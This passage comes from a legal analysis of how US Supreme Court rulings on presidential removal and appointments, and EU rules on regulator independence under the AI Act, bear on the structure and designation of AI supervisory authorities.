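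Roberts objected that this approach had no limit, since the same reasoning would let Congress put the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department beyond the President's control. Sotomayor answered that Congress had not done so in the 90 years that *Humphrey's Executor* had been the law.

Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but was uneasy about the consequences. Congress gave the commissions broad powers to write rules and judge cases, possibly because it expected them to be independent, and the President now controls all of those powers. He imagined a business out of favour with the White House surviving an investigation by one agency, then facing a hostile rule from a second and an in-house case at a third. Congress could take the powers back, but a President would probably veto the bill, so Gorsuch wants the courts to limit how much power Congress can delegate.

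### The Federal Reserve exception

The Supreme Court made one exception on the same day. In August 2025, President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to leave in place an order keeping her in office while she sues. It held that a governor is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that a social media post telling her to resign did not meet that standard. The Court did not decide whether the President has good cause to dismiss her.

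Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal was unconstitutional, a claim the government had not made. The majority rejected his argument on historical grounds. In 1791 the First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, whose directors answered only to private shareholders, and the Second Bank followed in 1816 with similar independence. The founders believed that even a suspicion of political interference could ruin confidence in the currency, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to those banks.

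Justice Barrett, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Justice Sotomayor asked why concern about political interference should protect only agencies that influence monetary policy.

An AI regulator could make a reasonable case for similar treatment based on its purpose, but its case based on history would be weaker. A President might want a model cleared before an election, or blocked because its developer had quarrelled with the White House, much as a President might want lower interest rates. The majority in *Cook* also refused to treat the tradition of central banking as "trapped in amber". The exception nevertheless rests on the Federal Reserve's history as well as its purpose. The Congressional Research Service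 suggests that courts assessing other bodies may look for analogues from the founding era, and an AI regulator would struggle to find one.

In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor offered as early examples of independent bodies a commission that managed the national debt, a board that oversaw the Mint and a commission that settled the states' accounts from the Revolutionary War. The majority held that the President could have removed the members of all three from those roles. All three also dealt with public money. The federal inspection of steamboats, whose boilers often exploded, is closer to AI safety. Under an 1852 law, the President appointed the supervising inspectors with the Senate's consent, and the law gave them no express protection from dismissal. The law came too late to be evidence of what the founders thought, but it does not support the case for independence either.

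Congress might try to use the exception by giving AI supervision to the Federal Reserve, but the U.S. Supreme Court left little room for this. In a footnote, the majority upheld the Federal Reserve with its existing powers but declined to suggest that Congress could add others "attenuated from monetary policy". Federal Reserve examiners can presumably keep checking how a bank uses AI in lending, because they already supervise banks. But licensing frontier models would be hard to connect to monetary policy.

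### Four AI bodies under the new rule

*Slaughter* decided the fate of one agency's commissioners. How far it governs an AI body depends on what the body can do to companies.

| Body | Can Congress protect its leaders from dismissal at will? | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| The FTC, enforcing against AI firms | No | Settled by *Slaughter* |
| A new AI commission that writes rules, sues and penalises | No | Inference, but a very short one |
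| A testing centre with no power to compel | Possibly, if it is outside the executive branch | Inference; the Court left the point open |
| An AI adjudicator | Doubtful inside a regulator, more plausible in a separate tribunal | Open |

Since the ruling, an AI company can no longer resist an FTC case by arguing that the commissioners are too independent of the President. It is more likely to worry that they are not independent enough, because the President can now set the commission's priorities on AI and dismiss anyone who resists. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans. A company that suspected a case was politically motivated would have to argue bias or retaliation, and the outcome would depend on the facts.

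The law is almost as clear for a new AI commission. Suppose Congress created a five-member body to license frontier models, with seven-year terms and the FTC's old removal clause. Because the commission would write binding rules and penalise developers, the President could dismiss all five members at any time without cause. Formally, *Slaughter* covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar clauses at dozens of other agencies as on "precarious legal footing", and it is hard to see what would distinguish the AI commission from those agencies.

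The commission could keep multiple members and fixed terms, though without protection from removal, a term only sets the latest date by which a member must leave. Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority for important decisions. Including the old removal clause would now do more harm than good, because it would not bind the President and would give every company the commission pursued a constitutional objection to raise.

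A testing centre with no coercive power has the best chance of being independent from the President. The majority in *Slaughter* accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power. Roberts cited an earlier distinction between suing people, which is executive, and work "of an investigative and informative nature", which can simply help Congress to legislate. He wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions, as long as it does not force them on the President. A centre that tested models with developers' consent and reported its findings to Congress might qualify.

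Whether the centre's director could be protected from dismissal would depend largely on where Congress put the centre. The present centre, CAISI, is inside the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the President can dismiss at will. Protecting its director there would place an independent official inside the President's own hierarchy. The protection would be safer in the legislative branch, where the Government Accountability Office already audits federal programmes for Congress. But a centre there could never become a regulator, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom only Congress can remove may not execute the laws. If Congress later required developers to submit their models and attached penalties, it would have to move the work to the executive branch and give up the director's protection.

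The argument for protecting a body's leaders from removal might fail even if the body has no coercive powers. Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies that the ruling is likely to transform, although the board only investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations, and does not regulate anyone. The majority did not say whether she was right about the board. If the President can remove its members at will, the leaders of a testing centre in the executive branch are unlikely to have stronger protection.

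The removal question is hardest for a body that adjudicates AI cases. Congress might want a specialist judge, protected from removal at will, to decide penalties against developers. The *Slaughter* majority counted the FTC's in-house adjudication among its executive powers, which weighs against such protection, but it expressly left open whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts outside the main judiciary, such as the Tax Court.

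A separate tribunal that only decided cases would have a stronger claim to protection from presidential removal. In 1958 the Supreme Court protected the members of a commission that ruled on compensation claims from the Second World War, and the majority in *Slaughter* described that commission as solely adjudicatory without overruling the decision. But the 1958 ruling drew its reasoning from *Humphrey's Executor* and has lost that support. Litigation over the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mostly hears federal employees' appeals, also suggests that a tribunal's members might not be protected. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the President to keep one of the board's members out of office during her lawsuit because it found that the board probably exercised considerable executive power. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against her that December.

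A judge employed by the regulator is in a weaker position. Many agencies use administrative law judges to hear cases in-house. An agency can dismiss these judges only for good cause, which the Merit Systems Protection Board must confirm. Courts disagreed about this protection well before *Slaughter*. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld it for the Labor Department's judges. The next year the Fifth Circuit struck it down for the SEC's, partly because two layers of protection separated the judges from the President. In February 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer defend these protections.

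*Slaughter* may have helped these judges. If the President can dismiss an agency's leaders at will, one of the layers of removal protection that troubled the Fifth Circuit is gone. The judges would still have to persuade a court that the remaining layer is acceptable for someone who decides cases against private companies.

### Inferior officers and the civil service

Most of the people who would do the daily work of AI enforcement rank below agency heads. Some are inferior officers, who have significant authority but work under a superior. Others are civil servants, ordinary employees with statutory protection against arbitrary dismissal. *Slaughter* did not expressly decide whether Congress can restrict the removal of either group.

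Two older precedents support removal protection for inferior officers. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that when Congress lets the head of a department appoint an inferior officer, it can also limit that officer's removal. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court upheld removal protection for an independent counsel who investigated senior officials. *Slaughter* did not overrule either case, and Gorsuch described its holding as one about principal officers, the senior officials whom the Senate must confirm.

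The majority's reasoning is harder to limit. Roberts quoted with approval James Madison's "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers up to the President. Sotomayor pointed out that an official protected from removal breaks that chain at any rank. At the hearing, the government did not deny that the logic of its position extended to inferior officers and perhaps to career civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language on dismissal was exceptionally broad, and found it notable that the Court had made no exception for the civil service.

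According to the Congressional Research Service, courts will have to decide whether the President can personally dismiss an inferior officer whom a department head appointed, and whether Congress can still restrict the department head's own power to dismiss that officer. The first question could matter if the chief examiner at a federal AI office refused to approve the release of a dangerous model. A President who could not dismiss the examiner directly would have to persuade the secretary to do it, or find a secretary who would, which would take longer and leave a more visible record.

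For ordinary civil servants, reclassification is a more immediate threat than a court ruling. Their protection from dismissal has an exception for jobs that involve confidential work on policy, and a President can move posts into that exception. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 federal rule added tens of thousands of positions to it, in both executive departments and independent agencies. If the government classified AI evaluators this way, they would lose their protection without any court reconsidering *Perkins*.

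### Who must appoint and who must supervise

The Appointments Clause of Article II governs how federal officers are appointed. Anyone who holds a continuing federal position and has significant authority is an officer. The President must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can by law let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers alone. Agencies can hire everyone else as ordinary employees. Companies like to bring challenges under this clause because the outcome depends on records of who signed what. Three recent Supreme Court cases show how an agency can make an invalid appointment.

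The first concerned Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser who promoted a retirement strategy called "Buckets of Money". An administrative law judge at the SEC found that he had misled clients, fined him $300,000 and barred him from the industry for life. SEC staff, rather than the commissioners, had chosen the judge. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the judge was an officer because he held a permanent post and could take testimony, rule on evidence and enforce his orders during a hearing. The commissioners, as the head of a department, should therefore have appointed him, even though they could review his decisions. Lucia won a new hearing before a different judge.

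An AI office could repeat the SEC's mistake of treating the judges who hear its cases as ordinary employees. If Congress let the Commerce Department penalise developers, the official who heard those cases would almost certainly be an officer, so the Commerce secretary would have to make the appointment. The director of NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, could not do it, because NIST is only one part of the department. The members of a separate AI commission could appoint the judge together, since the Supreme Court has treated the SEC's commissioners as the collective head of a department, but they could not leave the choice to their staff.

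*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) dealt with supervision. Arthrex, a medical device company, lost a patent when three administrative patent judges ruled it invalid. The Commerce secretary had appointed the judges, which is a proper way to appoint inferior officers, but no Senate-confirmed official in the executive branch could overturn their decision. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that inferior officers could not make final decisions for the executive branch in this way. It gave the Patent Office's Senate-confirmed director the power to review the judges' decisions, rather than abolishing the judges or requiring the Senate to confirm more than 200 of them.

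*Arthrex* makes it legally risky to give technical experts the final say on AI. A law might create a panel of scientists to decide whether a model is safe to release and forbid politicians to interfere. If the secretary appointed the panel and nobody could reverse its decisions, a developer whose model was rejected could use *Arthrex* to challenge the decision. To avoid this, Congress could have the Senate confirm every panellist, which would be slow, or let a Senate-confirmed official overrule the panel. Most legislators would choose the second option, which would end the panel's independence.

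In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the appointments of the 16 volunteer specialists on the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends medical screening and treatment. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers must cover what the task force rates highly, free of charge to the patient. Braidwood, a Texas company that objected to covering HIV-prevention drugs, argued that the members had so much power that the Senate should have confirmed them. The statute seemed to support the company, since it describes the task force as independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure.

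The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that the members are inferior officers because the health secretary can dismiss them at will and can block a recommendation before insurers have to follow it. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion read the promise of independence narrowly, to mean that members can form their own judgment but cannot impose it on the secretary. Such a body thus survives because a superior can dismiss its experts and overrule them, an arrangement close to the one *Slaughter* requires for agency heads.

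The justices also disagreed about whether Congress had given the secretary the power to appoint the members. The statute required the director of an agency within the department to "convene" the task force, and for years that director chose the members. The majority found the secretary's authority by reading the statute together with a 1966 reorganisation plan for the department. Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought Congress had never granted it. Congress could have prevented the dispute by stating in the statute that the secretary appoints the members.

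Expert panels are an obvious way to write AI standards because the technology changes faster than legislation, so an AI office would probably use this precedent most. If a panel only advised a secretary who then issued the rule, its members would probably not be officers. If developers automatically had to follow the panel's standards, the office would need to show who appointed the members, who could dismiss them and who could stop a standard from taking effect.

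New offices also tend to open before their permanent leaders arrive. If a statute requires the Senate to confirm an AI regulator's director, the President can usually install a temporary one, but the Federal Vacancies Reform Act limits who can serve and for how long. In December 2025 the appeals court for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Alina Habba could not lawfully run the federal prosecutor's office in New Jersey. The administration had tried several ways to keep her there without Senate confirmation. An AI company that received an order from a director installed in a similar way could challenge the order on similar grounds.

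Informal supervision, such as the reported arrangement between CAISI's senior officials and presidential advisers, could also create legal problems. It raises little difficulty under the Appointments Clause as long as the centre only tests models by agreement. If Congress let the centre issue orders, however, a developer could question who was really directing the officials who signed them. Inferior officers need a Senate-confirmed superior, and most White House advisers are not Senate-confirmed. The Commerce secretary is, but would have to retain the power to overrule the centre's decisions.

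## Independence as a legal duty in the European Union

Since *Slaughter*, an American regulator is open to legal challenge if Congress has protected its leaders from removal by the President. In the European Union, by contrast, a regulator's structure can be unlawful because it gives ministers too much influence. EU laws on data protection, energy and telecoms require member states to keep their regulators independent, and the European Commission can sue states that fail to do so in the Court of Justice. The AI Act imposes a similar duty on national authorities, but in weaker terms, and the duty does not cover the Commission's own AI Office.

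Lawyers use "independence" for several relationships. A regulator should be independent of the firms it supervises, so a developer should have no say in who inspects it. The regulator may also have to be independent of ministers, so that the government cannot tell it what to decide. Impartiality concerns individual cases, so an official who owns shares in a developer's main competitor should not handle that developer's file, even if the authority itself is independent of industry and government. Few governments defend biased officials or regulators controlled by industry, so the leading court cases are mostly about independence from ministers.

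### What Article 70 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, the AI Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The stated purpose is to safeguard the objectivity of their work and ensure that they apply the Act. Member states must also give them enough resources and expert staff. The 2026 Omnibus changed only the article's paragraph on guidance to companies, so the independence requirement still applies.

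Data protection authorities must meet a stricter test. A 1995 directive required them to act "with complete independence". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the phrase and added details about what it means, none of which appear in Article 70. Members of an authority may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and the authority chooses its own staff and has its own public budget.

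The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1972* (2018) also obliges member states to guarantee the independence of telecoms regulators. *Article 8 of Directive (EU) 2018/1972*, as reproduced by LawPlayer, allows only appeal bodies to suspend or overturn a regulator's decisions, an explicit safeguard that Article 70 of the AI Act lacks.

The phrase in Article 70 matches one in a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks. Ministries and ordinary government agencies do much of this checking, on goods such as toys and machinery. The borrowed wording suggests that the legislature was more concerned with inspectors' honesty than with their freedom from ministerial control.

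The AI Act applies the stricter test to some sensitive systems. Under Article 74(8), a data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, must supervise high-risk AI for policing, border control, the courts and elections. A member state can therefore need two kinds of AI authority, one more independent of its government than the other.

### How the Court of Justice reads "complete independence"

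The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Germany* (2010). Germany's regional governments oversaw the authorities that checked how private companies handled personal data. The governments could influence the authorities' decisions, or cancel and replace them. Germany argued that "complete independence" meant independence from the companies the authorities supervised, and that government oversight was merely the administration checking itself.

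The Court disagreed. It held that a public body is normally independent if it can act freely, without instructions or pressure, and that the word "complete" also excluded indirect influence. A regional government might favour a company that mattered to the local economy, or might want a company's data for tax collection or policing. The "mere risk" of political influence was enough to break the rule, because an authority might engage in "prior compliance", deciding cases the way it thought its overseers wanted.

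The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had thought the Commission should have to prove that the oversight did some harm, and SCL's *The Independence Illusion* agrees with him. Although it is normally fair to ask for proof, an authority that anticipates a minister's wishes does not need to be instructed, so there is no instruction on record.

Austria had gone further than Germany to protect its data protection commission, whose members by law took no instructions. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice held that this was necessary but not sufficient. It found three defects:

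- The member who ran the commission's daily business was a federal official. A superior in the civil service supervised that official and could influence promotion.
- The commission's office staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, which the commission was supposed to supervise.
- The Chancellor could demand information about any aspect of the commission's work at any time.

The Court did not object to everything that tied the commission to the government. A data protection authority's money could come through a ministry's budget, as long as the ministry did not use its control of staff and equipment to influence decisions. (The GDPR has since required a separate budget.)

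András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term, but had to leave at the end of 2011, almost three years early, when the government replaced his office with a new authority. Hungary argued that it was free to reorganise its institutions and that the new authority was itself independent. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice agreed that a state may change its model, but held that it must let the person in office serve the full term unless the law's own grounds for removal apply. Otherwise, every supervisor would work under the threat of being removed through a reorganisation.

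After *Slaughter*, an American court would probably treat the legal protection of Jóri's term as the problem, not his early removal.

### Energy regulators and the objection from democracy

In September 2021, the Court applied similar reasoning to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for energy, telecoms and other networks. German law let the federal government bind the agency with regulations on matters such as how to calculate electricity and gas network charges, but EU energy directives reserved those decisions for the regulator alone. According to White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*, the ruling requires the regulator to be independent of the national legislature as well as the government. The Bundesnetzagentur (2021) accepted that it would have to change how it worked, and Germany amended its energy law in 2023 to give it those decision-making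 powers.

Germany raised the same constitutional objection in both its cases. It argued that officials who can interfere with citizens and companies should answer to a minister, who answers to parliament, which in turn answers to voters, and that voters cannot correct an authority outside this chain.

In its 2010 judgment, the Court of Justice replied that democracy does not require every public body to belong to the government hierarchy. Parliament or the government can still appoint an authority's leaders. The legislature defines the authority's powers and can require it to report on its work, and the courts can review its decisions. In the energy case, the Court added that those affected must be able to use this review in practice. Companies must be able to challenge a regulator before a body independent of the parties and of any government (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case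 C-718/18 / Judgment*, 2021).

This reply is more convincing for data protection than for energy. A data protection authority mostly applies rules that a legislature wrote. A regulator that decides how to calculate network charges makes policy that moves money between consumers and companies, and a court reviews only whether that policy is lawful, not whether it is wise. The law firm Becker Büttner Held warned that the Bundesnetzagentur could become a "super-agency" that makes and applies its own law, according to Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence of German network regulator*. National AI authorities are closer to data protection authorities, since they mostly enforce duties in the AI Act and technical standards.

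The energy cases also show that governments can keep some control. Slovakia's president went to the country's constitutional court over a law that let the government appoint and dismiss the energy regulator's chair. Agence Europe's *Court states European directive on electricity market does not prohibit a government* reports that the Court of Justice accepted such a power in 2020, provided that the regulator's independence was properly guaranteed.

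### How far these rulings carry over to AI authorities

No court has interpreted Article 70. A challenger's best argument relies on *Commission v Germany*, where the Court first defined "independence" for public bodies in general, as freedom from instructions and pressure, and only then considered what "complete" added. Article 70 uses the word "independently", so the general definition arguably applies to AI authorities too. It would also be hard to argue that Article 70 concerns only an authority's conduct and not its institutional position, because the 1995 directive likewise described how authorities should *act*, and the Court still examined who supervised their staff.

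Some scholars think the Court is moving towards one standard of independence for all regulators. *The Independence of National Regulatory Authorities* (2021), a commentary on the Slovak case, examines whether EU law now has a general concept of independence, and suggests that the Court has applied principles from one field to another without saying so.

The arguments against reading Article 70 as requiring complete independence are stronger. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the treaties require independent supervision of data protection, as the Court stressed in the Austrian and Hungarian cases, but the Charter has no comparable provision on AI. The energy rulings rested on directives with detailed clauses about instructions. If Article 70 already required complete independence, the separate rule for policing, borders, courts and elections would be largely redundant. The AI Act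 also leaves states considerable freedom in organising their authorities, as *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* observes.

A court would therefore probably read Article 70 as a duty to decide cases objectively, with enough distance from ministers to make that credible. The last column of the table applies that reading, and all its entries are inferences.

| Arrangement | Data protection authority | Ordinary AI Act authority |
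|---|---|---|
| A minister orders the result of a case | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| A ministry can cancel or replace decisions | Unlawful | Doubtful, especially if the ministry has a stake in the outcome |
| The staff belong to a ministry that the authority supervises | Unlawful | Doubtful |
| The government removes the head early by reorganising | Unlawful | Open |
| The government appoints the head | Lawful | Lawful |

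In the cases against Germany, Austria and Hungary, the Commission asked the Court to declare that the state had broken EU law. No company was trying to cancel a fine. A developer fined by an AI authority would also have to persuade a national court that the authority's closeness to a ministry made the fine itself unlawful, even if no minister had shown any interest in the case.

### Italy, Spain, Germany and Ireland

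Italy has assigned AI supervision to agencies close to the government. Its AI law of September 2025 made the National Cybersecurity Agency the main market surveillance authority and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. The prime minister directs national cybersecurity policy and appoints and can dismiss the cybersecurity agency's director. In 2024, Italy's data protection authority had told parliament and the government that AI supervision needed an independent body and had offered to do the job.

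In its November 2024 comments on the Italian draft, the Commission reminded Italy, according to Italian press reports, that the authorities overseeing AI in policing, border control, justice and elections needed the same independence as data protection authorities. The AI Act makes the same distinction between these areas and others. Critics therefore have a good argument about police face recognition, for example, but a much weaker one about an AI system that screens job applicants. A company could test the point by asking an Italian court whether an agency whose director the prime minister can dismiss at will can meet the stricter standard.

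Spain created an AI supervision agency, AESIA, in 2023. It has its own legal personality, but it is attached to the ministry for digital policy, and the ministry's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI chairs it. That official is also responsible for promoting Spain's AI industry, the kind of mixed interest that worried the Court in the German case. Spain's draft AI law of March 2025 reduced the risk by assigning border control systems to the data protection agency, the courts' systems to the judiciary's governing council and election systems to the electoral board. Its designation of AESIA as contact point was still awaiting final adoption when the European Commission compiled its list.

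In a September 2025 draft law, the German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency at the centre of the 2021 energy ruling, as its main AI authority. The draft proposed an independent chamber inside the agency to oversee the sensitive systems. Germany's data protection authorities objected that this work was meant for them under the AI Act. The Act also allows another body to do it if that body meets the same conditions, so the dispute would depend on whether the chamber meets them. After the Austrian case, a court would look beyond a clause forbidding instructions and ask who employs the chamber's staff and decides their promotions.

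The 2021 ruling applied energy directives, so it does not make the agency independent when it supervises AI. The agency could be independent of ministers when it sets electricity charges and when one of its chambers supervises police AI, but subject to ordinary ministerial supervision for everything else.

Ireland's position looks weakest on paper. The Commission lists the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment as Ireland's contact point, and under Article 70 a contact point must be a market surveillance authority. A minister can treat companies impartially but cannot be independent of the government. However, the contact point mainly coordinates, and the Irish government announced in 2025 that a national AI office would take over the role. A complaint would be stronger if the minister personally decided on a penalty against a technology company that employs many people in Dublin.

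No court has ruled on any of these arrangements under Article 70. The Commission first has to deal with the more basic problem that many states were late in naming any authority. It might also hesitate to enforce the independence requirement because its own AI enforcers work for politicians.

### What the Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The original AI Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed the underlying model, as when a developer runs a chatbot on its own model. The Omnibus made that competence exclusive and widened it.

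The final text from the Council of the EU limits the transfer. National authorities keep oversight of AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, and of those that help run critical infrastructure. They also remain responsible for most organisations that use an AI system they did not develop. If a hospital uses a developer's chatbot, the AI Office supervises the developer and the national authority supervises the hospital.

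The Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, and some additional ones. It can enter and seal business premises, order a company to explain how its system works, and make a company's commitments binding. It can impose fines and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, and recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. The Office must also notify the relevant national authority before taking a system off a country's market.

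The Omnibus transferred powers to the AI Office without extending to it the duty of independence that Article 70 imposes on national authorities. The operative article mentions only the powers of market surveillance authorities. An introductory recital refers to their "powers and responsibilities", which a company could cite as evidence that the duty was transferred too, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

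The exceptions also leave a gap. The one for policing covers systems that law enforcement authorities themselves provide, and the one for justice does not mention elections. So if a private company built a tool for the police on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office alone would supervise the company. Yet Article 74(8), which the Omnibus left unchanged, requires an authority as independent as a data protection regulator to supervise the same tool. The Omnibus would probably prevail because it is the later law and uses the word "exclusively", but a company or a displaced national authority could credibly argue that Article 74(8) still applies.

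### The AI Office inside the Commission

Marcelin notes that the AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission. Political leaders can therefore overrule the Office, roughly as American constitutional law would require for a regulator. The European Parliament's 2023 version of the Act instead called for an AI Office with its own legal personality as "an independent body of the Union". That office would mostly have coordinated national authorities, without the enforcement powers that the Commission's office has now.

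One argument for a separate agency is that the Commission also proposes legislation, negotiates trade agreements and promotes European AI companies. The Office is part of a department that does much of this promotion. In September 2025, the Commission delayed a €2.95 billion antitrust fine on Google, reportedly because its trade commissioner was worried about American tariffs. It imposed the fine within days, but the episode suggests that trade policy can affect the timing of enforcement. Regional German governments could have interfered with data protection for similar economic reasons, and the Court did not require proof that any had.

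Supporters of the present arrangement can point out that the treaties require commissioners to be completely independent and forbid them to take instructions from any government. This protects the Office from national governments, but not from the commissioners' own priorities. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission, which gives voters someone to hold responsible. The Omnibus also gives a practical reason: the Commission already enforces the rules on general-purpose models and large platforms, and a single enforcer can be consistent in how it treats a model, the chatbot built on it and the platform that hosts it.

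An agency would not necessarily be freer of politics, because member states' representatives usually sit on the management boards of EU agencies. The Meroni doctrine would also limit the agency's discretion, and the agency would need time to recruit specialists. The Omnibus provides for the AI Office to have "adequate resources", but only subject to the normal budget process.

On balance, the case for moving AI enforcement out of the Commission is stronger as policy than as law. No EU rule obliges the Commission to keep its AI enforcers independent of its commissioners, and the Charter's guarantee of independent supervision covers only personal data. A company is more likely to succeed by alleging bias in its own case. The Charter entitles everyone to impartial treatment by EU institutions, and X has made a broader fairness argument against the Commission's combination of roles under the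 Digital Services Act. A developer could ask the EU courts to annul a decision if a commissioner publicly declared it guilty before the AI Office had finished investigating, or if the file showed that a trade negotiation had determined the size of the fine. It would not have to show that the Office belongs outside the Commission.

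## Designation: when member states fail to name or empower an authority

A properly independent national AI authority can still lose in court because its government never finished setting it up. The AI Act leaves most of this legal work to national parliaments, and most member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025.

### From announcement to penalties

Designation is the process by which a member state makes a public body its authority under an EU law. It has four stages:

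- Announcement: a minister or a draft bill identifies the body that will do the job. This has no legal effect.
- Naming in law: a statute, decree or other binding act makes the body the authority.
- Powers: the law lets the body demand documents, inspect premises and order corrections.
- Penalties: the law fixes the fines, who imposes them and by what procedure.

After a state announces its authority, one statute can cover all the remaining steps, but many states have handled them separately. The European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a letter sent to every government in June 2025, treated appointing authorities, empowering them and setting penalties as separate tasks. The Commission asked each state to identify the legal act that designated its authorities and the national rules that gave them their powers. States without such an act had to report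 when they expected to adopt one.

Suppose a minister in a member state announces that the telecoms regulator will police AI. The regulator learns that a call centre uses software to read its employees' emotions, which the AI Act has prohibited in most workplaces since February 2025. It demands the software's documentation and then fines the call centre €200,000. The call centre asks a court which law made the telecoms regulator the AI authority, which law let it demand the documents and which law set the fine. If the regulator has only the minister's announcement, it can cite no national law for any of these, and the court would almost certainly cancel the fine even though the call centre broke the rule. A one-line act naming the regulator would make it the AI authority but would not authorise it to demand the documents or set the fine.

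### How many states have an authority

Published counts differ widely because they measure different stages. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* looked at laws and announcements in the week before the deadline. The Commission lists only each state's single point of contact. The research firm Cullen International (2026) surveyed national AI laws in 19 countries. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute tracks whether each state has designated both kinds of authority that the Act requires.

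| Count | Date | Result | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* | 2 August 2025 | 2 of 27 | States that had named their authorities in law by the deadline |
| European Commission | March 2026 | 8 of 27 | Contact points on its public list, three of them awaiting final adoption |
| Cullen International | April 2026 | 3 of 19 surveyed | States with a national AI law in place |
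| Future of Life Institute | 17 June 2026 | 9 of 27 | States that had designated both a market surveillance and a notifying authority |

The June count is the most recent with a firm date. Another 12 states had a pending bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had neither authority.

None of these totals counts only the authorities that can impose fines. For example, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses' AI Act compliance* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the Irish government designated 15 existing bodies in September 2025 and announced that it was among the few fully ready to enforce the Act. The Future of Life Institute counts Ireland as complete, but Cullen International, which also surveyed Ireland, found a national AI law only in Denmark, Finland and Italy. Ireland had used a statutory instrument, a type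 of ministerial regulation, and naming the bodies in one does not necessarily give them the power to impose penalties.

The Commission's list does not reliably show which authorities have legal power. In spring 2026 it had no entry for Denmark, although a Danish law had named the contact point in August 2025. A missing entry may mean only that the Commission is still considering the state's notification.

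Only Denmark and Lithuania met the deadline in law, and Denmark is the clearer example. Its Law No. 467 took effect on the day of the deadline and made the Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the coordinating market surveillance authority and the contact point. The data protection authority and the body that administers the courts also supervise AI systems.

Luxembourg's government introduced a bill in December 2024, eight months before the deadline, to make the data protection commission the main AI authority. Parliament was still reviewing the bill when the deadline passed, and it was still a draft in June 2026. The European Commission's list nevertheless gave the data protection commission as Luxembourg's contact point, marked as awaiting adoption, although no national law had yet given it the new role.

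*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays to slow parliaments, politics and disputes over which body gets which powers. France reportedly spent months on such disputes, and an early election delayed Germany. Hungary's government resolved in 2024 that an unidentified "Organisation" would do all the work, and only later named a minister and the national accreditation body. In Czechia, the telecoms regulator ČTÚ (2026) held a webinar in June on what companies could expect from the country's future AI supervisor, while the bill that would give ČTÚ that role was still a proposal.

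### The Digital Services Act cases

The Commission has already taken member states to court over this kind of failure under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Each state had until 17 February 2024 to designate and empower a Digital Services Coordinator, its main authority for platforms, and also had to set penalties. An infringement procedure starts with a letter of formal notice, followed by a final warning called a reasoned opinion. The Commission can then refer the case to the Court of Justice.

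On 7 May 2025 the Commission decided to refer Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the Court, according to *EU refers Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal to court*. Only Poland had failed to designate a coordinator, according to Kroet in *European Commission sues five countries for not applying digital platform rules*. The other four had named one without giving it the powers it needed. The Commission also sent Bulgaria a reasoned opinion that day for failing to designate a coordinator, empower it and set penalties, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*.

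| State | What was missing in May 2025 | What has held it up | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | A designated and empowered coordinator | A presidential veto in January 2026 blocked the first bill | New government bill sent to parliament in June 2026 |
| Czechia | Powers | The powers are in a wider bill on the digital economy | Committees had dealt with the bill by June 2026 |
| Spain | Powers and penalty rules | No law adopted; Spain does not dispute the failure | Commission sued in December 2025 |
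| Cyprus | Powers | Not publicly explained by the Commission | Referral decided; no reported judgment |
| Portugal | Powers | Not publicly explained by the Commission | Referral decided; no reported judgment |

As of early December 2026, the Court does not appear to have given judgment in any of the five cases. A decision to refer a state to the Court does not itself start a lawsuit, and the Commission filed its application against Spain seven months after deciding to refer it.

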